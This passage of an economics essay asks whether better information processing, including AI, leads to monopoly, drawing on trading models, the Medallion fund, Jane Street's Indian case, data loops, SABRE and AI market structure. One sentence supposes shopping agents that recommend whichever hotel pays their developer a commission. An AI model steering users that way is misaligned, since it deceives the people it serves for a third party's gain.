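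The Department of Justice (2026) called the remedies substantial relief, while Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that they change very little for Google's monopolies. None of the remedies were in force by mid-November, when Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported that the two sides were still working through the final judgment and that Google intended to appeal the 2025 ruling. Perlman (2026) reports in *Google Will Seek To Pause Ad Tech Case For DOJ Appeal* that Google also plans to ask a New York court to postpone a related private trial, due in April 2027.

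Marketing Brew's *Google won't have to sell off ad exchange in ad-tech monopoly case* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has sued Amazon, alleging that it secretly inflated prices in its advertising auctions. Amazon strongly disputes the claim.

### When buyers and regulators can process more

Brinkema's decision will let publishers get data on AdX's bids, including the losing ones. Google must also provide a file for each advertisement that DFP places, listing the candidate prices, any adjustments and the reason the winner won. Digiday's *Google avoided (yet another) breakup* suggests that access to auction data could help publishers see how pricing works and compare other companies' tools.

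The files will be useless to a publisher that can't process them. Ynet's *גוגל על ספסל הנאשמים* ("Google in the dock") reports Google's claim that its systems handle about 55 million requests a second. A large newspaper group could write software to search its own files for signs of unfair treatment. A small website would need to buy that analysis, which cheap AI could make affordable.

Better tools for buyers would also change the hotel example. Suppose most guests have an AI agent that adds up the full cost of a stay, so that only one guest in ten still pays £40 for extras. The first hotel now earns an average of only £4 per guest from extras and must charge £96 for the room to break even. For an informed guest, the room plus the £5 of trouble comes to £101, so they would choose the honest hotel at £100. With these numbers, informed guests prefer the honest hotel once fewer than one guest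 in eight pays for the extras. The tools therefore don't have to reach everybody, and guests without one also benefit if the honest hotel takes over the market.

Sellers can respond to easy price comparison by hiding part of the price, as the memory shops on Pricewatch did with delivery charges. Pricewatch then limited those charges, which worked better than asking customers to be more careful. A buyer's AI agent might be weaker than the seller's, and participants in Project Deal didn't notice when their agents were weaker. Other agents might recommend whichever hotel pays their developer a commission.

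If Arora and colleagues are right about the hidden dense subgraph problem, no amount of intelligence will let a buyer find a well-made trap from the public records. But regulators can also set rules for how sellers build products and look inside a firm. The monitor in the Google case will have access to the company's documents, employees and source code, and so won't need to infer what the software does from millions of auction results.

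## Trading on better information

Being better at processing information leads to profit more directly in financial markets than in almost any other business. Someone who works out that a £10 share is worth £11 needs only another trader willing to sell, not a factory, customers or votes. The evidence might even be in the company's published accounts. If better thinking were enough to own everything, we would expect someone to have done it through the stock market by now.

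### How prices give knowledge away

A trader who buys a share pushes its price up, and everybody can see the price. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, modelled a market in which part of a share's future return is predictable, but only to traders who pay a fixed cost to research it. The others can only look at the price. A high price often means the researchers have found good news, but it could also mean that few shares happen to be available. Since the other traders can't tell which, they can infer only some of what the researchers know.

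Research becomes less profitable as more traders do it, because the price reveals more of what they learn and each of them has fewer uninformed people to trade with. Traders take up or give up research until the extra profit just covers the cost. If the supply of the asset never varied, the price would reveal everything the researchers learned, so nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did research, somebody could profit by starting, so the market would never reach an equilibrium.

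In this model, informed traders make more money from trading but end up no better off once they have paid for their research. That result depends on everyone being able to buy the same research at the same price. A trader who could get it for half the price would end up better off than the others.

In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) studied a market in which only one trader knows what a share is worth. Kyle calls this trader an insider, but the mathematics is the same for someone who has analysed public data better than anyone else. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash for a house. Market makers, the dealers who take the other side of every order, see only the total of all orders. They raise the price when there is more buying than selling, because some of the buying may come from the insider.

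Let v be the share's true value and p₀ the value that everyone else expects. The standard deviation of the true value around p₀ is σv, which measures how much the insider knows that others don't. The standard deviation of the noise traders' net orders is σu. In the version with a single round of trading, Kyle's solution is

insider's order = (σu / σv) × (v − p₀)

price = p₀ + λ × (total net orders), where λ = σv / (2σu)

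insider's average profit = σv × σu / 2

Suppose that p₀ is £10, σv is £1 and σu is 10,000 shares. The price then rises by 1p for every 200 shares of net buying. An insider who knows that the share is worth £11 buys 10,000, which raises the expected price to £10.50 and leaves a profit of about £5,000. Buying 20,000 would raise the expected price to £11 and leave no profit. Market makers break even on average, so the £5,000 comes from the noise traders. If they traded twice as much, the insider could make twice the profit.

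The insider's wealth doesn't appear in the formula, so once the insider can afford the 10,000 shares, having a hundred times as much money adds nothing to the profit. This is a problem for premise 4, because the insider can't reinvest the profit to earn more from the same insight. The profit could pay for research into other shares, but the gain from each new insight would have its own limit.

Competition reduces the profit further. If two traders both know the true value, the same method gives each of them about £2,400 instead of £5,000. With ten such traders, each makes about £290.

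An insider who has all day to trade can earn more by splitting the order, since small purchases are easier to hide among the noise traders' orders. With continuous trading, the insider's average profit is twice as high as in a single round. But the price moves steadily towards the true value and reaches it by the end of the day, when the insider has nothing left to exploit.

### When better forecasters take over

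A trader who keeps having new insights could still compound a small advantage over many years. Someone who starts with 1 per cent of all wealth faces people who together have 99 times as much. The time needed to catch up with them is

years to own half = ln 99 / edge

where the edge is the difference between the two annual growth rates, continuously compounded. The table also shows how long it would take starting from a millionth of all wealth, which for the world's households is roughly half a billion dollars.

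| Edge (percentage points a year) | Years to own half, starting with 1% | Years to own half, starting with a millionth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 460 | 1,382 |
| 2 | 230 | 691 |
| 5 | 92 | 276 |
| 10 | 46 | 138 |

Most fund managers would be delighted to beat the market by one percentage point every year. An investor who did so, starting with 1 per cent of all wealth, would need more than four centuries to own half of it. Even that assumes that the edge doesn't shrink as the fortune grows, and that every heir is equally skilled and reinvests everything.

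Economists have asked whether better forecasts alone would produce a steady edge. Take a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. One investor knows this, and all the others think the coin is fair. Everybody divides their savings between bets on heads and bets on tails, in proportion to how likely they think each result is. When the coin lands heads, the informed investor's wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 (0.6/0.5) relative to everyone else's, and when it lands tails, the factor is 0.8 (0.4/0.5). The average growth rate is

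0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.02

or about 2 per cent a toss. Starting with 1 per cent of the wealth, the informed investor would typically own half after about 230 tosses and almost all of it in the end.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that in complete markets, where people can bet on every possible event, who survives in the long run depends only on people's beliefs and how patient they are. If they are all equally patient, those who learn the truth take the wealth from those who don't. Alvaro Sandroni had published a similar result in 2000.

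An investor with better forecasts can still lose to investors who spend less. If the informed investor spends 4 per cent of their wealth between tosses and the others spend 1 per cent, the extra spending costs about 3 per cent a toss and the better forecasts earn back only 2, so the informed investor gradually loses everything to the others.

Real markets are also incomplete, so an engineer who correctly foresees that the local factory will close may have no way to bet on it. Blume and Easley show that better forecasters don't necessarily win in such markets. For instance, people who are too optimistic about their investments might therefore save more and end up richer than those who judge correctly.

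Uninformed people have a good defence even in a complete market. In the coin example, someone with no opinion could hold the same mix of bets as everybody else put together. If they save at the average rate, their share of total wealth never changes, however good the informed investor is. An index fund, which holds shares in proportion to their market value, protects ordinary savers in nearly the same way, much as tossing a coin protects a player in matching pennies. The protection isn't perfect, because these funds charge fees and have to trade when the index changes, which faster traders can anticipate.

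The informed investor can also lose by betting too much. Staking half of one's savings on heads at even odds gives an average growth rate of

0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.034

so the money shrinks by about 3 per cent a toss in the long run, although every one of the bets is favourable.

Something like this may have happened in July 2026 to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet on AI companies. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner launched it in early 2025 with less than $1 billion. Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’* reports that it had grown to around $45 billion by early July, then lost 67 per cent in a month. The fund had borrowed heavily, which multiplies losses. If a fund borrows as much as it owns and the shares it holds fall by a third, it loses two thirds of its own money. As prices dropped, its lenders demanded more cash, so it had to sell when few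 people wanted to buy. Aschenbrenner's forecasts about AI could still turn out to be right, but the fund had to sell many of its shares before anyone could know.

### What clever investors and fast firms earn

Finland's army tests the intelligence of nearly all young men. Mark Grinblatt, Matti Keloharju and Juhani Linnainmaa matched these scores to records of who owned and traded shares. In a 2011 paper, they found that men with higher scores were more likely to own shares, even among the affluent. These men also spread their money over more companies and got a better return for the risk they took. In a 2012 paper, the researchers found that higher-scoring men were better at choosing shares and timing trades, and traded at better prices.

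These results support premise 2, but the decision to own shares may matter as much as skill at trading them. If shares return 6 per cent a year and a savings account 1 per cent, £10,000 grows over thirty years to about £57,000 in shares and £13,000 in the account. The shareholder's gain doesn't require anyone else to lose, and anyone with some savings can get the same return by buying an index fund. Share ownership might also help explain why Bastani and colleagues found that cognitive ability is more closely related to income from assets than to income from work.

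Better information technology could nevertheless widen the gap. Marcin Kacperczyk, Jaromir Nosal and Luminita Stevens (2019) modelled a market in which some investors can process more information than others. As technology improves, sophisticated investors put more money into risky assets that they understand well. The others trade less and move into safer assets, which protects them from cleverer traders but earns them less, so inequality in capital income grows. The model fits several trends in American data, but this is weaker evidence than tracking investors of known ability would provide.

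Some trading firms have an advantage of a few millionths of a second. When a price changes on one exchange, related prices elsewhere are briefly out of date, and the first firm to respond can trade at the old price. Ordinary trading records show only the winner of each race. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) obtained the London Stock Exchange's message records, which also include failed attempts, so they could see who lost.

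"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found about one race between traders per minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of London's largest listed companies. The most common races lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second, in which time light travels 1.5 to 3 kilometres. Races made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

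This business is highly concentrated and hard for a newcomer to enter. But the six firms often lose races to one another, and the average race is worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that the races cost other investors about 50p on every £10,000 they trade, or about $5 billion a year across stock markets worldwide.

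The advantage also depends on exchanges processing orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Budish and others have proposed collecting orders for a fraction of a second and matching them in an auction. A firm whose order arrived a few millionths of a second early would then gain almost nothing. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that ending the races would cut what everyone else pays to trade immediately by about 17 per cent.

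### The fund that stopped growing

The Medallion fund's advantage is much harder to dismiss as small. Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician James Simons, has run the fund since 1988. Its computers search past prices for patterns, most of which predict only slightly better than chance, and spread the money over an enormous number of trades. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman reported in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that Medallion's returns over three decades had averaged about 66 per cent a year before fees and about 39 per cent after them.

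At 39 per cent a year, $10 billion would grow in 28 years to $100 trillion, roughly the value of all the world's listed shares. Medallion never approached that size because Renaissance deliberately kept it at around $10 billion for much of its history. The company pushed out the last outside investors in the 2000s and regularly pays profits to its owners and staff instead of reinvesting them all.

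Kyle's model explains why Renaissance would want to limit the size of its Medallion fund. Larger trades move prices further, so a fund that relies on many tiny advantages would soon lose them if it grew. Renaissance also runs much larger funds for outside investors. These funds hold their shares for longer and have done far worse. In 2020 they lost money while Medallion had one of its best years.

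The Medallion fund is strong evidence for premise 2 and shows that a group of clever people can keep a trading advantage for more than thirty years. Secrecy probably helped, since ten firms using the same methods would each have earned much less. But the gains stopped compounding long before the fund came close to controlling the market.

They did bring political influence, but wealth from the same advantage in processing information went to opposite sides of the 2016 election. Simons was one of the largest donors to the Democratic Party, while Robert Mercer, who helped run Renaissance, was an important backer of Donald Trump.

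### Jane Street in India

Jane Street, a trading firm founded in New York in 2000, has kept growing by trading in more markets. VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026) reports record net trading revenue of $39.6 billion for 2025. IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* reports that the firm passed this figure in the first seven months of 2026, despite losing $15 billion in July, partly through its exposure to Situational Awareness. Some of the earlier gains came from stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, so not all of the revenue came from skilful trading. Jane Street is very large for a trading firm, but its 2025 revenue equals only about 0.04 per cent of the value of the world's listed shares.

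India was one of Jane Street's most profitable markets. According to Fortune (2025), the trading firm made $4.3 billion there in a little over two years. On 3 July 2025 India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), temporarily barred it from trading and accused it of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of twelve bank shares. SEBI put the unlawful gains at 48.4 billion rupees, or about $570 million.

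The accusation concerns options, which are contracts whose value depends on where the index ends up. A call option gains value when the index rises and a put option when it falls. On the days these options expire, far more money is at stake in them than in the shares. On 17 January 2024, options trading was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the underlying shares. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the order, which describes that day in detail.

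Bank shares had opened sharply lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. SEBI says that Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth of bank shares and futures (contracts to buy shares at a later date) that morning. In most of these shares it accounted for 15 to 25 per cent of all trading. Its buying supported the Bank Nifty index, making calls more expensive and puts cheaper. Meanwhile the firm sold calls and bought puts, betting that the index would fall. This bet was 7.3 times as large as its purchases of shares and futures. From 11.49 it sold nearly all the shares and futures at a loss, and the index fell. Jane Street made 7.3 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options that day.

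SEBI tried to measure the effect on prices by adding up how far each trade's price was above or below the previous trade's. On this measure, Jane Street's morning purchases pushed the index up by 49,048 points and everyone else's trades pushed it down by 49,194. But the index had opened at only 46,574, so by the same measure it would have dropped below zero without Jane Street. The figures are good evidence that the firm was buying aggressively, but they don't show how far its buying moved the index.

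Jane Street denies manipulation and has described the trades as ordinary arbitrage, buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Pure arbitrage needs two sides of about the same size, so it can't easily explain the ratio of 7.3 to 1. But a trader who expects an index to fall can legally bet on it. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports the firm's argument that the shares rose or fell regardless of what it did, and sometimes rose while it was selling. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* says two official reviews in late 2024 reportedly found no proof that the firm's trades had moved the index to benefit its options.

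No court has decided who is right. SEBI's order is interim, and its investigation continues. SEBI lifted the ban on 21 July 2025 after Jane Street deposited the disputed money, but the firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026. It has appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal for more of SEBI's records, including who was on the other side of its trades. Tiwari (2026), in *Jane Street appeal*, reports that on 21 October the tribunal reserved its decision on that request.

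If SEBI is right, Jane Street made those profits mainly by using its money to mislead people who watched the index, rather than by forecasting better. But the alleged gains are only about 13 per cent of the 365 billion rupees the firm earned in India between January 2023 and March 2025, and SEBI itself says that large profits are no sign of illegality. The firm may therefore have earned most of the money by trading better than the people on the other side.

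Many of those people were amateurs, and India had an unusually large supply of what Kyle calls noise traders. About 1.6 million individuals and firms traded Bank Nifty options on 17 January 2024. The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents* cites SEBI research showing that 91 per cent of individual traders lost money on futures and options in the year to March 2025. Together they lost more than a trillion rupees, including fees and taxes.

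Kyle's formula implies that professionals will earn less if noise traders trade less. India has since introduced restrictions to protect amateurs, which reduced the volume of options trading. Simon and Raghavan (2026) report in *Quadeye's global profit jump offsets slump in India options income* that the main Indian business of Quadeye, one of the country's biggest high-speed trading firms, made 56 per cent less profit in the year to March 2026. The whole group's profit fell by only about a tenth, because it made more money abroad.

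## How better processing could turn into monopoly

Renaissance limited the size of the Medallion fund because larger trades would have moved prices against it. A supermarket chain that forecasts demand unusually well can keep expanding, because a program that works out how much bread to bake for one shop can do the same for a thousand, and each extra shop adds to the profit. But rival chains still have shops, suppliers and loyal customers, so better forecasts alone would not leave shoppers without alternatives and are not enough to support Premise 4.

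Fixed costs alone could turn better processing into a monopoly. Suppose a forecasting system costs £10 million a year, however many shops use it, and reduces waste by 2 per cent of sales. A chain with £1 billion of sales would save £20 million, so the system is worth buying. A chain with £100 million of sales would save only £2 million, so it isn't. The large chain can then undercut the small one and still make a profit. It loses this advantage once small chains can rent such a system from a software company for a monthly fee instead of building their own.

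Network effects can also help a large firm stay ahead, because some products become more useful as more people use them. A new social network is of little use to someone whose friends are all on the old one. Even so, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that MySpace's users left quickly once Facebook arrived. A firm might also control a channel that its rivals need to reach customers, as Google did in online advertising. Better processing matters most directly when it brings in more customers, whose data then improve the processing.

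### More customers, more data

*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) describes firms that each try to predict a changing target, such as what shoppers will want next season. The more accurate a firm's prediction, the better its product. Every sale produces data about the target, so firms that sell more learn more, but old data becomes less useful as the target changes.

They measure a firm's knowledge as 1 divided by its average squared forecasting error. For a firm that doesn't trade data, a slightly simplified version of their rule is

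next year's knowledge = 1 / (this year's squared error + drift) + new data

Suppose drift adds 0.1 to the squared error each year. Let quality be 1 minus the squared error, and let each year's new data be twice the quality, because better products sell more. A firm that starts with a squared error of 0.9 has a quality of 0.1. Its knowledge next year is 1/(0.9 + 0.1) + 0.2 = 1.2, so its squared error falls to 1/1.2 = 0.83 and its quality rises to 0.17. The table shows quality, multiplied by 100, for this firm and an identical newcomer that starts three years later.

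| Years since the newcomer started | Older firm's quality | Newcomer's quality | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 45 | 10 | 35 |
| 1 | 59 | 17 | 42 |
| 2 | 68 | 29 | 39 |
| 4 | 76 | 59 | 17 |
| 6 | 78 | 73 | 5 |

At first the returns to data increase. The newcomer's quality rises by 7 points in its first year, 12 in its second and 16 in its third, because each improvement brings more sales and more data. After that the gains shrink, since a firm that already forecasts well has little left to learn. Large firms also have more knowledge to lose when the thing they are forecasting changes. A firm near the top loses about a third of its knowledge this way each year, compared with a tenth for the newcomer. Both firms end up with a quality of about 79.

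The newcomer catches up because its sales depend only on its own quality. Farboodi and Veldkamp likewise assume that every firm is too small to affect market prices, so their model can explain why a firm grows large but not why it would end up without rivals. If the older firm's better product instead takes half the newcomer's sales, and therefore half its data, the newcomer's quality falls from 10 to 9, then 8, then 5, and is almost zero by the fourth year. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a model of AI companies, where several firms can coexist unless the data loop is strong enough for one firm to take the whole market.

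A newcomer with patient investors can sell at a loss until it has enough data. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became very profitable. The newcomer could also buy data, and *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) argues that start-ups gain more from the same amount of data than firms that already have plenty. But the firms with the most useful data may not want to sell it to a competitor. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026), which models products such as robots that improve through use, finds that competition can lead firms to keep their data separate even when pooling it would help everyone. Whether pooling helps depends largely on how long extra experience keeps improving the product.

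Better tools for using data might even reduce concentration. *Data Economy and Market Concentration in a Model of Firm Dynamics* (Konishi, 2026) adds the data loop to a standard model in which firms enter, grow and close. As firms in the model become better at using data, the largest firms' share of sales first rises and then falls. Once small firms can learn a lot from a little data, large firms gain little from their extra data.

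The results would be different if firms used their data for research, because inventions can build on earlier ones, while forecasts can't improve beyond perfect accuracy. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that data can then sustain growth indefinitely, so a leader would not reach a limit where others could catch up.

### What a head office can know

Another problem for large firms is that the people in charge don't know what is happening in every branch. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty, and no planner could collect it all. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) apply this argument to firms and ask what happens when AI can gather and process much more of this knowledge.

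In a hypothetical chain of cafés, the head office can coordinate the cafés if it owns them. Local managers who own their cafés have more reason to learn what their neighbourhood likes, because they could still profit from that knowledge if they left the chain. When some of that knowledge exists only in a manager's head, it is better for the manager to own the café. When the knowledge can be recorded, the head office can have it too, but may not have time to use it.

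In their model, central ownership is better whenever

g > (N / K) × (1 + a × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

N is the number of cafés, and K is how many of them the head office can follow closely. The gain from coordination, g, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when the head office runs the cafés together. The manager's independence, a, is the fraction of that effort's value that she could get without the head office. With 100 cafés and a = 0.1, a head office that can follow only 20 of them needs coordination to make effort 5.5 times as valuable. If it can follow all 100, a factor of 1.1 is enough. (Central ownership can sometimes be better even when the condition doesn't hold.)

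AI could raise K, and it can also turn local knowledge into records that a head office can use. Simpler software already did some of this in the 1980s. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to promote and when to hand out free samples. Walmart started linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock.

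Local people can lose a lot from this even when the business as a whole does better. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives the example of a wholesaler and a shopkeeper who both have essential knowledge and split the revenue equally. Suppose each is £30,000 better off after allowing for the cost of their effort. The wholesaler then gets software that knows local demand as well as the shopkeeper does. In the model, the total benefit rises from £60,000 to £80,000, but the wholesaler gets all of it and pays the shopkeeper just enough to make the work worthwhile.

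This makes large firms more likely, but several large chains could buy the same software. The software could also help small firms stay independent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that if a head office's knowledge became easy to transfer, local owners could use it without giving up their businesses. People may also remain better at cases that rarely appear in the data, and laws may require a human on site. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to matter less as AI improves.

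### Do computers make industries more concentrated?

US industries have become more concentrated since firms started using computers heavily. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest retailers had less than 15 per cent of retail sales in the 1970s and have more than 40 per cent today. Across the private sector, the top four firms' share of sales in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest more in information technology tend to grow larger, and their sales grow faster than their staff.

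Large firms can more easily afford expensive systems, so a link between firm size and the use of such systems doesn't prove that the technology made the firms large. The economist James Bessen found that big investments in software tended to come before increases in market share. That is better evidence that software helps firms grow, although a firm that already planned to expand might buy the software first.

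David Autor and colleagues argued in 2020 that the winners, which they called superstar firms, were mostly more productive than their competitors. Productivity tended to grow faster in industries that became more concentrated. The share of income going to workers fell mainly because sales moved to firms that had always spent relatively little of their revenue on wages. On this view, customers moved to the better firms, as they should in a competitive market.

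In the same year, Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger reported a more worrying estimate, that the average US firm charged 21 per cent more than the cost of producing one extra unit in 1980 and 61 per cent more in 2016. Such a large increase could mean that firms had gained market power, but software can also raise this markup without making customers worse off. Suppose a firm sells a product for £100 that costs £90 to make, plus £5 in overheads. It then invests in systems that cut the production cost to £60 but raise overheads to £30, and it lowers the price to £95. Its markup rises from 11 to 58 per cent, but its profit is still £5 and its customers pay less.

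Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Matias Covarrubias, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon found that concentration in the 1990s mostly came with tougher price competition and more productive leading firms. After 2000, it more often came with higher prices, weaker investment and leading firms that were harder to displace. A firm could win customers through efficiency and then use its size to keep competitors out.

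Walmart's effect on Independence, Iowa, shows how quickly a large retailer can displace local rivals. Brynjolfsson and Benzell report that its new shop sold $10 million of goods in 1985, but the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. Most of the other $7.9 million presumably came from other local shops, and a dozen businesses closed over the next four years. Shoppers had chosen Walmart, but the closures left them with fewer alternatives if it raised its prices.

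None of this amounts to monopoly. Four retailers with 40 per cent of national sales still compete with one another and with other retailers. Much of the national increase also came from chains spreading into more towns, which doesn't necessarily leave shoppers in any one town with less choice. The evidence supports the claim that better processing helps firms grow, but gives much weaker support to the later steps in premise 4.

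### SABRE and the travel agents

American Airlines' booking system, SABRE, shows how a processing advantage can become power over competitors. The airline built it with IBM in the early 1960s to keep track of its seats. Airways Magazine's *How SABRE Transformed Aviation and IT* says American could take bookings faster and with fewer errors than airlines that still worked by hand. Other airlines soon had computers too, but American gained a more lasting advantage from the terminals it put in travel agencies starting in 1976, after airlines had failed to set up a shared system.

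Travel agents could use SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, to book flights on many airlines, including American's competitors. Most agencies had terminals from only one provider. *Distribution at American Airlines (A)*, a business case study, explains that each system used different commands, and that using a second one would have meant keeping duplicate accounts. By 1986, 10,600 agencies had a total of 44,300 SABRE terminals, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

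American controlled the order of flights on those screens and ranked its own higher than they deserved. Busy agents tended to book what they saw first. The newspaper quoted an estimate that if each of about 50,000 terminals diverted one trip a month to American, its competitors would lose $120 million a year. That works out to 600,000 trips a year at $200 each.

*Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry* (Rezendes, 1988) summarised for Congress a government study with better measurements. The airlines that owned booking systems estimated that the systems had raised their ticket revenue by 9 to 24 per cent before November 1984, when a federal rule banned biased displays, and by 9 to 15 per cent afterwards. The Department of Transportation's own estimate for the later period was 12 to 40 per cent. Both later ranges are wide, but they suggest that the advantage survived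 the ban.

The department thought that agents favoured the airline that supplied their system because they had a close business relationship with it. GAO, the congressional watchdog for which Rezendes worked, noted that technical differences could still make the owner's flights easier and more reliable to book. Some of the extra bookings may have had nothing to do with the computers. SABRE had 91 per cent of the business in Dallas, but American had a hub there, so agents would have sold many American tickets anyway.

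The 1984 rules also required owners to charge every airline the same booking fees. An earlier GAO report found that American and United responded by setting uniform fees that were higher overall. By 1986 a competitor usually paid $1.85 for each flight that an agent booked, and a journey with one change counted as two flights. Rezendes reports that the two largest systems charged about double what a booking cost them, even when that cost included a reasonable profit. Airlines could hardly refuse to pay. Continental refused to pay one of the smaller systems for six weeks in 1984, and lost so much revenue that it gave in.

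Long contracts made it hard for agencies to leave a system. The rules allowed terms of up to five years, and an agency that left early could owe all the revenue the system would have earned from it over the remaining years. Fewer than one agency in twenty changed systems in 1986.

Yet American never came close to monopolising air travel. Rezendes gives SABRE 42 per cent of the booking-system market in 1986, but American had only 14.5 per cent of the airline market. A better position on the screen could win passengers who were choosing between similar flights, but it couldn't supply American with more planes, routes or airport gates. United also had a large booking system. SABRE is therefore good evidence that a firm can use better processing to control a channel and make its rivals pay to use it, but weak evidence that this leads to a monopoly of the whole industry.

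American's hold weakened when the way airlines sold tickets changed. American gave up its ownership of Sabre in 2000. The internet also let airlines sell tickets without an agent, and the five largest US carriers, which the American Antitrust Institute said had over 80 per cent of the domestic market, planned a joint website called Orbitz. The Department of Transportation explained that the rules came from a period when airlines owned the systems, depended heavily on travel agents, and dealt with agencies that mostly used one system. According to the Federal Register (2004), the government let most of the rules expire on 31 January 2004 and kept the ban on biased displays for only six more months. American's terminals had first reached travel agencies nearly 28 years earlier.

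### Is AI a natural monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. Railways are the usual example, because a second track between the same towns is expensive to build and may carry few extra passengers. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that AI has a similar cost structure, because training a model is expensive but answering one more question with it is cheap, so the average cost falls as customers increase. In 2024 he and Ganesh Sitaraman urged the government to act before the leading companies became too strong, for instance by regulating them like utilities or funding a public alternative.

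Crane (2024) goes further in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*: he expects AI and other new technologies to be so easy to scale up that a few enormous firms will dominate the economy, and he thinks competition law will be unable to stop them.

Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the size of the market. They suggest that OpenAI may have spent about $1 billion to train GPT-5 and perhaps $5 billion a year to run its models, while its 2025 revenue was about $13 billion. If these figures described the whole market, one firm could serve it for $6 billion, while four firms that each trained a model would spend $9 billion in total. That would make AI a natural monopoly by the strict definition, although Goldstein and Salib deny that it is one.

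The market could still support several firms. After running costs, it has $8 billion left, enough for eight training runs at $1 billion each. If a competitive model cost $5 billion to train, there would be room for only one firm. The number of firms depends on whether demand grows as fast as the cost of training a competitive model. These calculations leave out research costs and assume that competition doesn't lower prices, so the market would support fewer firms than they suggest. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading AI companies were losing money, but attribute this mainly to heavy investment in research and growth.

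They also argue that imitators can follow cheaply. The cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, so a $1 billion model would cost about $125 million to match after two years. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, while the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million, excluding the research that made the low cost possible. This should stop the leading companies from charging much for abilities that cheaper models also have. Falling costs are less reassuring where customers use AI to compete with one another. In a lawsuit or a bidding contest, someone using a cheap model that equals last year's best may still lose to someone using this year's best.

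Goldstein and Salib expect the data loop to be weak in AI. Developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, often on problems such as mathematics where a computer can check the answer. What they lack is good problems and training environments, which a company can build without many users. But Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could become important again if AI has to learn practical jobs, such as an electrician's, by watching people do them. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* also counts users' corrections to computer code as useful training data. The company with the most programmers as customers might therefore still have an advantage.

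Early in 2026, Goldstein and Salib counted roughly four leading AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Each could plausibly claim to have had the world's best model at some point in the previous two or three years. Google had an early lead in 2017, when it invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It also had plenty of money and computing power, but two newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic, later overtook it. The companies' products also differ enough that some customers may keep paying for two, perhaps one for mathematics and another for programming.

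Cheaper competitors limit what those companies can charge. Goldstein and Salib point out that developers such as Meta and DeepSeek regularly offer models, many of them free, that would have been among the best six months earlier. A firm with a lot of routine programming might well choose one of these. This looks more like an industry with a few strong leaders than a monopoly, although even four leaders can have considerable market power.

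Monopoly could also arise further up the supply chain. Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to companies that make general-purpose models, and accept that the markets for advanced chips and cloud computing look more concentrated. If every AI company had to buy from the same chipmaker, it could take much of the profit even while the AI companies competed fiercely, similar to how SABRE's owner collected fees from other airlines.

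AI companies could become very powerful without a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario in which the world economy grows by 10 per cent a year for about twenty years, and four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue by 2045. Competition keeps their profit margins at 1 per cent, so they can't overcharge anyone. But together they account for about 6 per cent of the world's economic activity, and many other firms would find it hard to operate without them.

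## Using information to hold rivals down

Premise 5 is about whether an actor can use superior information to suppress its rivals and keep them from growing. Suppressing a rival means stopping it from making customers a good offer, which is different from outcompeting it by winning those customers over. The dozen businesses that closed in Independence after Walmart arrived were outcompeted, because their customers preferred Walmart. Walmart would have been suppressing them if it had paid local hauliers to stop delivering to them.

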